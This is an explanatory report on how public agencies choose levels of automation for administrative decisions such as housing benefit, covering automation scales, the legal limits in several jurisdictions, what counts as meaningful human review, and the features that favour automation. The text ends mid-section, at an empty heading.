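# Choosing levels of automation for government decisions, and testing the guidance

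## What is a level of automation in a government decision?

Public bodies decide whether a person or firm gets a benefit or a permit, or has to pay a fine. Software does part of much of this work. In some offices it only fetches records for an official, while in others it works out the answer and sends the letter without an official seeing the case. The *level of automation* of a decision is the share of the work that software does, from none to all. An agency must choose a level for each kind of decision it makes, and many guides tell agencies how to choose. Most of these guides are based on expert opinion and consultation. Evidence could show whether they lead agencies to better choices, but anyone collecting it first needs to know what a level is, and there are several accounts of this that are not fully consistent.

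*Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2022) defines an *administrative decision* as a public body's unilateral determination of what is, or shall be, lawful in a specific case. The decision concerns an individual citizen or firm and rests on the facts of the case and the relevant legislation. "Unilateral" means that the public body does not need the citizen's agreement. The decision settles the case, though a complaint or appeal can reopen it. Drafting a policy or teaching a class is not an administrative decision, even when software helps. Administrative decisions vary greatly in difficulty. A speeding fine depends on one fact and one limit, while a ruling on what a factory may emit depends on many facts and several legal provisions.

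Harder decisions tend to need more *discretion*, the room the law leaves an official to choose among lawful outcomes. This plain legal sense is enough for most purposes, though Hupe (2013) found in *Dimensions of Discretion* that the word has many facets across law and other disciplines. Suppose a tenant applies for housing benefit after her employer cuts her hours. An invented statute sets the benefit by a formula from rent, income and household size. It deducts a fixed sum for every other adult in the home, but the authority may waive the deduction where it would cause hardship. The tenant's brother has moved in after a divorce and pays nothing. The official has no discretion in applying the formula but does in deciding on the waiver, since granting it and refusing it could both be lawful.

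Software and officials can share the work of deciding such a claim. The Swedish National Audit Office, whose figures Røhl reports, estimated that 13 national agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automated. In the other 16 million or so, software did part of the job and an official did the rest. There are several quite different ways to divide the work, and an agency has to choose one.

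### The engineers' scales

Engineers met this problem before administrators did, and for a long time they too treated it as either-or. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the traditional approach as one in which designers gave each task either to the human or to the machine. The best-known alternative came from work on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how an operator at the surface and a computer could divide the control of a submersible's arms and sensors. Their ten-step scale runs, in paraphrase:

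1. The human does the whole job and hands over only the execution.
2. The computer helps by setting out the options.
3. The computer sets out options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in good time to stop it.
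7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether the human should hear of it.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the human.

The important change comes between steps 5 and 6. Up to step 5, nothing happens until a person acts, but at step 6 the action goes ahead unless a person intervenes. The last four steps differ mainly in what the human finds out. That matters to the pilot of a submersible but is harder to apply to government, because the scale includes only one human and an administrative decision involves at least two, the official and the person whose rent is at stake. The tenant still needs to be told what the software did, even if the official already knows.

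The book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says that Sheridan and Verplank wanted their scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but the book replies that the original report was never meant to provide any. Other critics have since attacked levels as a scientific concept. The scale is the most famous list of levels, but it only provides terms for describing them, so anyone who uses it to recommend a level has to find the reasons elsewhere.

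A second weakness of a single ladder is that it has no obvious rung for a task whose stages are automated to different degrees. Sheridan, one of the ladder's inventors, helped to address this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Designers can automate each stage to its own degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the model includes criteria for choosing the degree, chiefly the effects on human performance. In the housing claim, acquisition means pulling the tenant's income from the tax register, and analysis means adding up the household's income and flagging that it exceeds a threshold. Selection means settling on an outcome, such as a grant with the deduction, and implementation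 means issuing the letter and starting the payments. An agency could automate the first, second and fourth stages completely and leave the third to an official.

### From the street to the system

Public administration scholars most often cite a coarser version, which describes whole organisations. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) distinguished three kinds of agency in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials handle individual cases with ample discretion, and computers only record data. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officials process cases through forms and decision trees on a computer, and detailed rules leave them little discretion. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, officials handle an individual case only if the citizen complains or objects, and the key employees are the people who design the system.

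Their main example is the Dutch system of student grants, which passed through all three. At first, officials had enormous leeway. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The first computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store student records and print the officers' decisions. In the four-stage model, the agency had begun to automate the first and last stages while people still did the choosing. By the early 1980s the computer was proposing decisions, and officers in practice pressed a button to accept them. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in elaborate detail. From then on, clerks typed in the students' forms, and the computer decided and printed the result. Ten years later, applicants were increasingly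 entering the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

The three labels describe how much staff still work on a case, including typing, which can differ from how much they decide. Røhl, like much of the later literature, matches "screen-level" with decision support, where software advises and an official decides. But by Bovens and Zouridis's own account, the Dutch agency was a screen-level bureaucracy after 1986, even though no official took part in the decision unless the student lodged an objection. When choosing a level of automation, who decides a case matters more than how much staff work on it.

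The three-part scheme does help show what happens to discretion when officials no longer make the decisions. The law removes some of it. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera, a computer network and a fixed tariff handled the ordinary case, and the law no longer permitted that reduction. The rest of the discretion moves to designers, who have to decide what a vague term means before they can program it. The administrative court rejected the way designers of the student finance system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. If software is to apply the waiver in the housing statute, someone will have to decide what "hardship" means, once and for every tenant.

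Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing or policing. Housing benefit clearly falls within the argument's scope.

### Six types, and one claim

Røhl built a finer classification specifically for administrative decisions. Its six types differ in decision authority, the degree to which the software's output determines the outcome.

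In *minimal automation* (type A), the official does nearly everything, using simple tools such as word processing. In *acquisition and presentation of data* (B), software compiles, registers and presents some or all of the relevant data. In *suggested procedural steps* (C), it also suggests what the official should do next. In *supported decisions* (D), it suggests a specific decision or a narrow range of them. Types E and F are both full automation. *Automated decisions* (E) follow static, explicit relations between input and output, meaning fixed rules that a person can read. *Autonomous decisions* (F) follow dynamic, implicit relations that the software derives from data by unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labelled right answers.

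The tenant's claim would pass through them like this.

| Type | Who gathers the facts | Who proposes an outcome | Who decides | Who can stop the decision before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Minimal automation | The official, from the tenant's papers and by telephone | The official | The official | The official, or a superior who has to sign |
| B. Acquisition and presentation of data | Software pulls income, rent and address records; the official fills gaps | The official | The official | The official, or a superior who has to sign |
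| C. Suggested procedural steps | As in B, and software prompts the official to ask about the brother | The official | The official | The official, or a superior who has to sign |
| D. Supported decisions | Software, with the official's additions | Software: "grant, with deduction" | The official, who accepts or changes the proposal | The official, by withholding approval |
| E. Automated decisions | Software, from registers and the online form | Nobody separately | Software, under fixed written rules | No official; the tenant can object afterwards |
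| F. Autonomous decisions | Software | Nobody separately | Software, under patterns that shift as new claims arrive | No official; the tenant can object afterwards |

Types C and D look similar but differ legally. Type C prompts an official about procedure, while type D proposes an outcome, and many of a public body's duties, such as the duty to give reasons, apply to the decision itself. Røhl gives a real example of each. A Danish child-protection system called DUBU leads social workers through the required steps but never suggests what to decide, so it is roughly type C. In the administration of US disability benefits, systems called QDD and Insight pick out likely "easy grants" and submit them to an official for approval, so these systems are roughly type D.

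The line between D and E is much less secure, because it depends on how officials behave. Røhl classifies what an organisation actually does, even if that differs from the specification. If officials approve every proposal without assessing it, out of habit or because the caseload leaves no time, the practice is type E even though the software still requires a click. The Dutch officers with their button were working this way by the early 1980s. An agency that specifies type D is therefore relying on its staff to assess each proposal, as well as on the software.

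Suppose the housing office's software issues every decision on Friday unless an official halts it first. None of the six arrangements covers this case, which is step 6 of the 1978 scale. Røhl left this step out after finding no instance of it in the literature on administrative decisions, but an agency could easily build such a system. It would amount to human review if an official examined each case before Friday, and to full automation with a delay if nobody did.

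Real programmes also mix types. In a study of Swedish driving-licence permits that Røhl cites, staff handled 5 percent of cases manually and 41 percent with partial automation, while software handled 54 percent alone. The housing office might similarly let software decide simple claims and send any claim with a second adult in the home to an official. No single level would then describe housing benefit, so a guide would have to say how finely to divide the programme before assigning a level to each part.

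### What is inside the software

None of these schemes describes how the software works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by technique into five classes, which fall into three groups for the purposes of this report.

People write *fixed rules* directly in code. The benefit-eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way, and their failures typically came from coding errors in the rules. Even readable code can be hard to understand, since thousands of interacting rules can be too many for anyone to keep in mind.

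*Statistical models* learn their rule from past cases. Auditors can inspect some of them directly. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 with a logistic regression, a formula that weights each factor, and auditors can read the weights. Other models, such as deep neural networks, are hard even for experts to inspect, so auditors have to test how they behave.

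Developers train *language models* on broad tasks such as predicting the next piece of a text. Agencies then adapt the models to particular work, usually without any control over the training. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on such models, wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An *agent* is typically a language model with access to tools and databases that let it carry out a series of steps instead of returning one answer.

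Each of these groups of techniques can be used at several levels of automation, so they can't be ranked with rules at the bottom and agents at the top. Fixed rules, the simplest of the three techniques, can tell the housing official which document is missing (type C), calculate a proposed benefit (D) or issue the decision (E). Dutch speeding fines have been fully automated this way for decades. A statistical model that estimates the chance of undeclared income can show the official its estimate (B), trigger an extra check (C), recommend refusal (D) or refuse the claim outright. A language model can summarise the tenancy agreement (B) or draft a decision letter for the official to approve (D), and an agency could also let it send the letter.

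The border between types E and F does not fit current systems well. Type E requires relations that are static and explicit, while type F requires relations that are dynamic and implicit. A language model that no longer learns while in use is static, but nobody can state the rule it follows, so it meets half of each definition. Both types are full automation, so the poor fit does not affect that classification. It does matter for the duty to give reasons. Røhl already considered that duty hard to reconcile with type F, and it is no easier to meet with a static model that nobody can interpret.

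An agent can influence a decision even if the housing office uses it only to complete the file, which sounds like type B. It may choose which registers to query, whether to write to the landlord, and which of two conflicting addresses to record as current. If it records the brother as a permanent resident, the official who later makes the decision starts from a household of two adults. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents shift the object of control from single outputs to the whole process. On that view, an agency would need to set limits for each step the agent takes, and the four-stage model is a better starting point for this than any single letter from A to F.

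Rystrøm and colleagues also object to classifying systems by their role alone. A system that "suggests" might return one risk score or several paragraphs of fluent argument, and the difference matters for governance. This objection seems right, and stating both the level of automation and the technique would address it. Researchers often don't state both. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on AI in government. In 31 percent, researchers motivated their work with a different type of system from the one they studied, and in 41 percent, they drew conclusions broader than their system supported. An agency may not learn much about officials who read a drafted letter from evidence about officials who read a risk score.

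### Three things one can validate

People who ask whether automated government "works" may have any of three objects in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

Testers can check the *system* by running the housing software on claims whose correct answers they already know and counting the errors, or by comparing its risk scores with what later turned out to be true. Objection procedures and courts check the *single decision*, which means asking whether a particular tenant got a lawful and correct answer on her own facts. Validating the *guidance* that led the agency to choose type D or type E means finding out whether different officials who apply it to the same kind of claim arrive at the same level, and whether agencies that follow it make better decisions than they otherwise would have.

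Success with one of these is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a guide rates housing benefit as routine, and the agency automates it fully. The software applies the formula and the deduction correctly, so it passes every test its developers set. But nobody wrote the waiver into the code, and no official considers hardship. The fault lies in the choice of level, so further testing of the calculation would not reveal it. Conversely, the guide may be sound and the agency may have officials decide claims that involve a second adult, but a mistake in the rent formula makes the software give them wrong figures.

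Appeals sometimes affect more than a single case, as when the Dutch court rejected the designers' reading of the travel-expense rules. But only people who object bring appeals, and a tenant who has never heard of the waiver is unlikely to object. A judge who corrects the decision in her case also doesn't learn how an official would have decided the same claim from the start. To test the guidance, someone has to compare automated decisions with officials' decisions, across many claims and at more than one level of automation.

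## Which levels of automation does the law allow?

An agency that compares levels of automation for housing benefit may find that the law rules some of them out, however well they would perform. A guide that weighs cost, accuracy and harm before checking the law could recommend an arrangement that a court would overturn. Jančát (2025) compared eleven EU countries in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States* and found no Slovak administrative procedure that the law lets software complete without an official. Even software that only informs officials can need a basis in statute. In 2021 Slovakia's Constitutional Court found that the tax administration had no legal basis for automatically scoring businesses' risk, regardless of whether a score led to a decision or to inaction.

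Elsewhere, most of the legal argument is about the border between decision support and full automation. Countries differ on what an agency needs before it may fully automate a decision.

### The European restriction

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, binds public bodies as well as firms. As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), its Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 would apply to a fully automated refusal of the tenant's claim. It would not apply if a company were refused a permit, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

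In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities jointly read the article as a prohibition, so that an agency breaks the law even if nobody objects. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, sounds like something a person has to invoke, but regulators enforce it as a prohibition. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the board of European data protection regulators, describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low ratings. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The GDPR may also change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that EU governments agreed their negotiating position on a package of amendments in October 2026.

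Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person gives explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision. Benefits and fines rarely involve a contract. Consent is doubtful when a tenant might lose her rent money by refusing. That leaves authorisation by law, so in effect national legislatures decide what is allowed. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards.

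### What national legislatures have answered

Germany alone has three different rules on full automation, all dating from 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows it only where a separate statute authorises it and the authority has no discretion. The tax code requires no separate authorisation, and discretion is in principle no obstacle. The social code also requires no separate authorisation, but staff must step in when something about the case gives them reason to. Jančát calls the result inconsistent, which seems right. The possibility of a waiver would rule out full automation of the tenant's claim if the invented housing statute came under section 35a, but not if the tax code's rule applied.

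None of these codes regulates software that advises an official who then makes the decision. Jančát regards this as a significant gap, because it leaves the authority to choose its own supporting systems, subject only to the general principles of administrative law. A guide has the most room to influence the choice here because statute gives the least direction.

French law permits both full and partial automation, with conditions. The authority must control the processing well enough to explain to each person, in detail, how the processing handled their case. Software may not decide an administrative appeal alone, and in 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled out machine-learning systems without any human control. Partial automation is more common in practice because few fully automated procedures could meet those conditions.

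Sweden has the most permissive rule of these countries. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lets one official, several officials jointly or an automated process take a decision. The section makes no exception for discretionary decisions, though authorities must still meet their usual duties, such as giving reasons. Finland added narrower provisions to its own Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. They let software decide a matter alone if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or once an official has dealt with the part that does. People must write the processing rules in advance, and anyone who gets less than they asked for must be able to ask the authority to reconsider.

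### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles turned a general prohibition into what Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls a more permissive framework led by safeguards. These articles, in the UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject*, require an authority to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Parallel rules for law enforcement, under *Automated individual decision-making* in the Data Protection Act 2018, came fully into force on the same day.

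Stricter limits remain for health, ethnicity and other special categories of data. An authority that relies on such data needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a legal or contractual basis. These limits could easily affect the housing waiver, because a tenant who pleads hardship will often mention an illness or disability, and the software that reads her claim then processes health data.

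A housing office that uses a fixed formula to decide benefit claims would be safer assuming that the articles apply. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), whose functions passed to a new Information Commission in September 2026. Under the draft, a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a human may not be making a decision of its own. The ICO's example is a shop that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. The housing office could argue that its formula works in the same way, but the argument looks weak because the formula analyses the tenant's income and household, and the draft lists approving or refusing a benefit among decisions with legal effect.

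Permission under the data protection rules in Articles 22A to 22D also doesn't give a public body the power to decide by computer. That power has to come from the legislation governing the benefit. For instance, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. An authority without such a provision has to argue that its general powers let it make decisions by software.

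### Express authority in Australia

Australia's federal drafting office asks for the power to be explicit every time. Under the OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which the Office of Parliamentary Counsel updated in March, a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority. The provision has to set out which decisions the system may make. It also has to name a natural person, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the system's decision as that person's own. (The list of usual nominees includes the agency itself where it is a separate legal entity, which is not a natural person in any ordinary sense.)

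The note is guidance for officials who prepare bills, and OPC warns that it is not a comprehensive statement of the law. The note doesn't establish that a court would annul every automated decision made without express words in legislation. A general statute could settle more, and Australia has been discussing one since a royal commission reported in 2023 on Robodebt, the unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, announced in July 2026, include a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General, but it is still only a plan. The *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, a private member's bill that Kate Chaney MP introduced on 7 September 2026, goes further. It would require transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast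 right to review.

The tenant's claim shows how far apart these rules are. In Germany, Sweden and Finland, national law applies alongside Article 22.

| Rule | May software alone apply the benefit formula? | May software alone refuse the hardship waiver? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if EU or national law authorises it, with safeguards | The same test applies |
| Germany, section 35a | Only if a separate statute authorises it | No |
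| Germany, social code | Yes, unless the case gives staff a reason to step in | Not if her circumstances give them that reason |
| Sweden | Yes | Section 28 contains no bar |
| Finland | Yes, under rules written in advance | Only after an official has considered hardship |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, with safeguards | Yes under data protection law, with tighter limits on health data; other public law may prevent it |
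| Australia, drafting guidance | Only with express authority | Only with express authority, after advice from the Attorney-General's Department |

### Why discretion causes trouble

Several of these rules prohibit or restrict automating discretionary decisions, and a doctrine applied by UK and Australian courts explains why. An authority must not *fetter* its discretion, which means binding itself in advance so firmly that nothing a person says could change the outcome. It may, for example, have a policy on hardship and follow it in most cases, but it must stay willing to consider an exception.

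Software makes it easy to break this rule. Suppose the housing office codes hardship as a household income below £15,000. A tenant with £16,000 and heavy costs for a disabled child gets an automatic refusal, and the program has no way to take her reason into account. OPC expects parliamentary committees to look for this fault, a system "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria" where each case should be decided on its merits. The office could probably avoid it by letting software grant the waiver below the threshold and sending everyone else who claims hardship to an official.

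Estonia's government proposed another solution in a bill it drafted in 2022. According to Jančát, the bill would let an authority automate a discretionary decision if it first published the algorithm and internal rules defining the exact scope of the discretion. It would still exclude self-learning algorithms. Publication would make the outcome predictable, but a published threshold can be just as inflexible as a secret one. The bill partly addresses this inflexibility by letting people challenge a decision on the ground that the authority overlooked relevant circumstances. It had not passed when Jančát wrote in 2025.

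A legislature can also remove the discretion, as the Dutch legislature did for speeding fines, and there is then none for full automation to fetter. An agency can't remove discretion by writing code, and a guide should not treat a programmer's definition of "hardship" as if parliament had enacted it.

The rule against fettering also applies when people are involved in decisions. If managers instruct housing officers to always follow the software's recommendation, the authority has fettered its discretion, even though an officer handles each case.

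### Does an official's signature settle it?

Agencies often hope that if an official signs each decision, it is not solely automated and the restrictions on full automation do not apply. Austrian courts come close to agreeing. They bar fully automated decisions unless a special statute allows them, because the responsible authority must have decisive influence over the outcome. But according to Jančát, they accept a decision that software has produced if an authorised person approves sending it.

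Data protection law demands more than that. The EU authorities' 2017 guidelines, which Rijo quotes, require meaningful involvement and "not a token review". The ICO's draft gives the fullest account of what "meaningful" involves. The official has to:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter the decision;
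- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The criteria come from a draft, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement if Parliament approves. UK law also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, since a reviewer may be unable to explain or challenge a complex profile.

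The legal effect of an official's review depends on when it happens. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes human review both as a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and as a compliance task in its own right. An official who examines the tenant's claim before the letter goes out can keep the decision from being solely automated. Reconsidering the claim after she complains is a safeguard, but the original decision was still solely automated. A guide that recommends "human review" therefore needs to state when the review happens to specify a level of automation.

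Sometimes the decision is made before an official sees the file. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the bank or landlord receiving it "draws strongly" on it. If a contractor scores benefit claims for fraud and officials refuse nearly every claim that scores above 80, then by the court's reasoning the score may be the decision, even if an official signs the refusal later. The ruling concerned a score that one company gave to another, so it may not extend directly to a score that an authority produces for its own staff. In that case, the test of meaningful involvement should lead to much the same result.

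Even when an official really does decide, UK public law also requires them to take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information first. The House of Lords set out this duty in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, reported in 1977. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies it to councils and warns that an authority may struggle in court if it cannot explain where a system's key inputs came from or how good they are. Suppose the software recommends refusing the waiver because it has recorded the tenant's brother as a permanent resident, based on an old address record. An officer who signs without asking about the record may have breached the duty, despite having full authority to disagree. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* places the duty within the courts' review of rationality, so an authority breaches it only when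 its inquiry was unreasonably limited, and an officer need not reconstruct every calculation.

A signature also does not supply reasons for a decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in 1985 that a system's inability to produce adequate reasons does not excuse poor ones, and Jančát concludes that Austrian law excludes "black box" algorithms from administrative decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in solely automated decisions. An organisation that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the competent authority or court. An agency that buys a model under a confidentiality clause should expect this problem.

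Who has to prove that an official was meaningfully involved depends on the kind of case. Under data protection law, the organisation must be able to show that it complies. According to Hogan Lovells (2026), the ICO's draft encourages automation as long as organisations can do this. The ICO therefore wants a record of how the human took part. In judicial review, the claimant normally has to prove the error, but a tenant usually knows very little about what happened on the officer's screen.

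A log of clicks would be poor evidence in either setting, because it records that someone approved the decision but would look the same if they had read nothing. A record of what the official opened, how long they spent and how often they changed the proposal is more useful, although a low rate of changes is ambiguous because the proposals may be right. The law sets no threshold for any of these. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently, so an agency shouldn't assume that common practice meets the standard. Whether officials who review in this way catch errors is a separate, empirical question.

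### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The high-risk category covers systems in fields such as education, migration and access to essential services.

This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it a few days beforehand, so many guides will have the wrong date. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which would include most of those that decide benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. Models lawfully on the market by then get a grace period while their design stays unchanged. The Act as originally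 adopted ended that grace period in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

Article 14 doesn't require an official to decide each case, so it does not by itself rule out full automation. An authority could comply with it by supervising the system as a whole and still breach Article 22 because nobody assessed the tenant's claim. The AI Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so a fixed-rule benefit calculator can fall outside the Act while Article 22 still covers its decisions.

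The Act also names *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and the organisations that deploy their systems. The division matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the housing office sets the caseload, which affects how much time staff have to check each recommendation.

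### What guidance has to ask first

The order of the legal questions matters, because a safeguard cannot make up for a missing power. Before it weighs anything else, guidance should take an agency through these:

1. Who does the statute empower to decide, and does that statute or a general code allow software to do it? If the jurisdiction requires express authority and there is none, full automation is unavailable until the legislature acts. Internal rules can bind an agency as well, as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does.
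2. Does any part of the decision involve discretion or a vague term such as "hardship"? The agency should separate that part and check whether the law reserves it for an official. If the law does not, the agency still needs a way to consider exceptions.
3. Does the decision concern a natural person and have legal or similarly significant effects, and will the software use health or other special-category data? The answers determine which data protection limits and safeguards apply.
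4. Can the proposed technique support the reasons, hearing and appeal that the law requires? A model that nobody can explain may be unlawful at a level where fixed rules would be acceptable.
5. Is the system high-risk under the AI Act, and from what date do the duties apply to it?
6. If an official is to decide, will that person have the information, time and authority to change the outcome before it takes effect, and what record will prove it? If the agency can't answer this, it should treat its proposal as full automation and go back to the statute.

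## Which features of a decision should set its level?

Where the law allows more than one level of automation, an agency has to choose based on the decision itself. Engineers drew up an early list of features to consider. Parasuraman and colleagues, whose model lets designers automate four stages of a task separately, recommend picking a provisional level and first checking its effects on the people who work with it: their mental workload; their situation awareness, meaning how well they understand what is going on; complacency, the failure to check automation that is usually right; and the loss of skills they no longer practise. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, the consequences of errors, and how easily the system works with other systems.

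In the housing office, an official who approves eighty proposals a day, nearly all of them correct, may stop checking them. After two years, the same official may be unable to work out an award by hand, and the office would not find out until the software failed. Putting human performance first makes sense when someone has to catch errors or take over. It helps less with full automation, where no official handles the case. Even then, the officials who still handle hard claims lose the practice they got from easy ones.

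Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind predict much. They write that human factors models were of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. An agency can still measure the four effects in a pilot. The bigger gap for government is that this scheme includes the tenant only under "the cost of errors". Most of the criteria for administrative decisions spell out what that phrase covers.

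### The task and its data

*Discretion* is a strong reason to keep an official, even without the legal limits on automating it. When a tenant pleads hardship, the outcome can depend on a fact that nobody thought to put on the form. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) offer one way to measure how far a service follows rules, which is to break it into tasks and calculate the share that are routine, meaning repetitive and easy to express as explicit rules. They identified 201 UK central government services that involve a decision. The measure's weakness is that a service can score as highly routine even though its one non-routine task settles the outcome. Housing benefit, for example, could easily involve a dozen clerical steps and a single decisive judgement about hardship.

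An agency can also give the same files to several officials who work separately. If they nearly always agree, automation would remove little judgement. If they disagree, someone has to read their reasons to find out why. The law may leave room for more than one answer, or the officials may just be inconsistent, which is an argument for automation.

*Volume* favours automation, because an agency pays once to build and test software and spreads the cost over every case. Straub and colleagues estimate that UK central government handles about a billion transactions with the public each year. About 143 million of them are complex but repetitive, and 84 percent of those are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each complex transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually. "Automatable" here describes only the tasks, not the consequences of a wrong answer.

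Case volumes can be hard to establish. The researchers found recorded volumes for only 118 of 377 services. They estimated the rest from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page, using a model that explained 81 percent of the variation. They also found that services come and go quickly, so a busy one may not last long enough to repay the cost of automating it. They advise automating general procedures that many services share. For a housing office, checking identity would be an obvious candidate.

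Automation also depends on *data quality*. Parycek, Schmid and Novak (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Automation in Administrative Procedures*, describe how Austria has paid family allowance without an application since 2015. When the registry office records a birth, software checks the conditions using the child's data and, if nothing is missing, carries out every remaining step up to payment. This works because official registers already hold the legally relevant facts. But no register records hardship, and an address register may still list a tenant's brother at her flat months after he has left.

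The housing office could measure data quality by taking a random sample of claims, checking the register entries with the tenants and their landlords, and counting the claims in which a wrong or missing entry would change the award. Counting every wrong entry would be misleading because many don't affect the award.

Poor data are a reason to involve an official, but only if the official can find out more than the software did. An official who reads the same outdated address adds nothing and may do harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI system that draws partly on evidence the person already has. The person treats the advice as independent and so counts the shared evidence twice. When little of the evidence overlaps, the advice always improves the person's decisions. At intermediate overlap, weak advice makes those decisions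 worse. This result is theoretical, but it suggests giving the housing official a source that the software lacked, such as a phone call to the tenant.

### The harm from a wrong decision

An agency can estimate *severity* by following up past decisions that turned out to be wrong and measuring the harm that followed, both to the tenant and to itself. It should do this separately for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants, because the two rarely do equal harm. Severe decisions need an official if officials lower the error rate, but if software makes fewer mistakes than officials, greater severity makes it more important to use the software.

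Two programmes with the same average harm per error can also need different arrangements if a few errors in one of them are disastrous. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who may override a default recommendation only a limited number of times. The best policy is to override when the gain exceeds the expected value of saving that override for later. The caseworker should therefore save overrides for rare cases when most gains are small and a few are enormous, but use them early and routinely when gains are fairly uniform. Similarly, an agency whose errors are occasionally disastrous should save its officials' time for the potential disasters, provided that something in the file helps to identify them.

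Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers there overrode the usual assignment most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although staffing and intake schedules could also produce that pattern.

*Reversibility* has two parts that an agency can measure: how much of the loss a corrected decision restores, and how long the correction takes. A back payment three months late gives the tenant her rent money, but not her flat if her landlord has already evicted her. Recovering an overpayment can balance the accounts but cause hardship for someone who has already spent the money. The more completely an agency can undo an error, the better the case for automating the decision and correcting mistakes afterwards.

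That only works if somebody notices the mistake. *How easily an error is noticed* depends partly on whether it hurts or favours the tenant. A tenant who is refused at least knows that something has happened, though she may not know that a waiver exists, while one who receives too much has less reason to ask questions. The office could thoroughly investigate a random sample of decisions, count how many of the errors had already come to light through complaints, and record how long the others had stood. Hidden errors are a reason for human review if the official could see them in the file. Otherwise the office would do better to spend the money on regular audits of this kind.

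### The people affected

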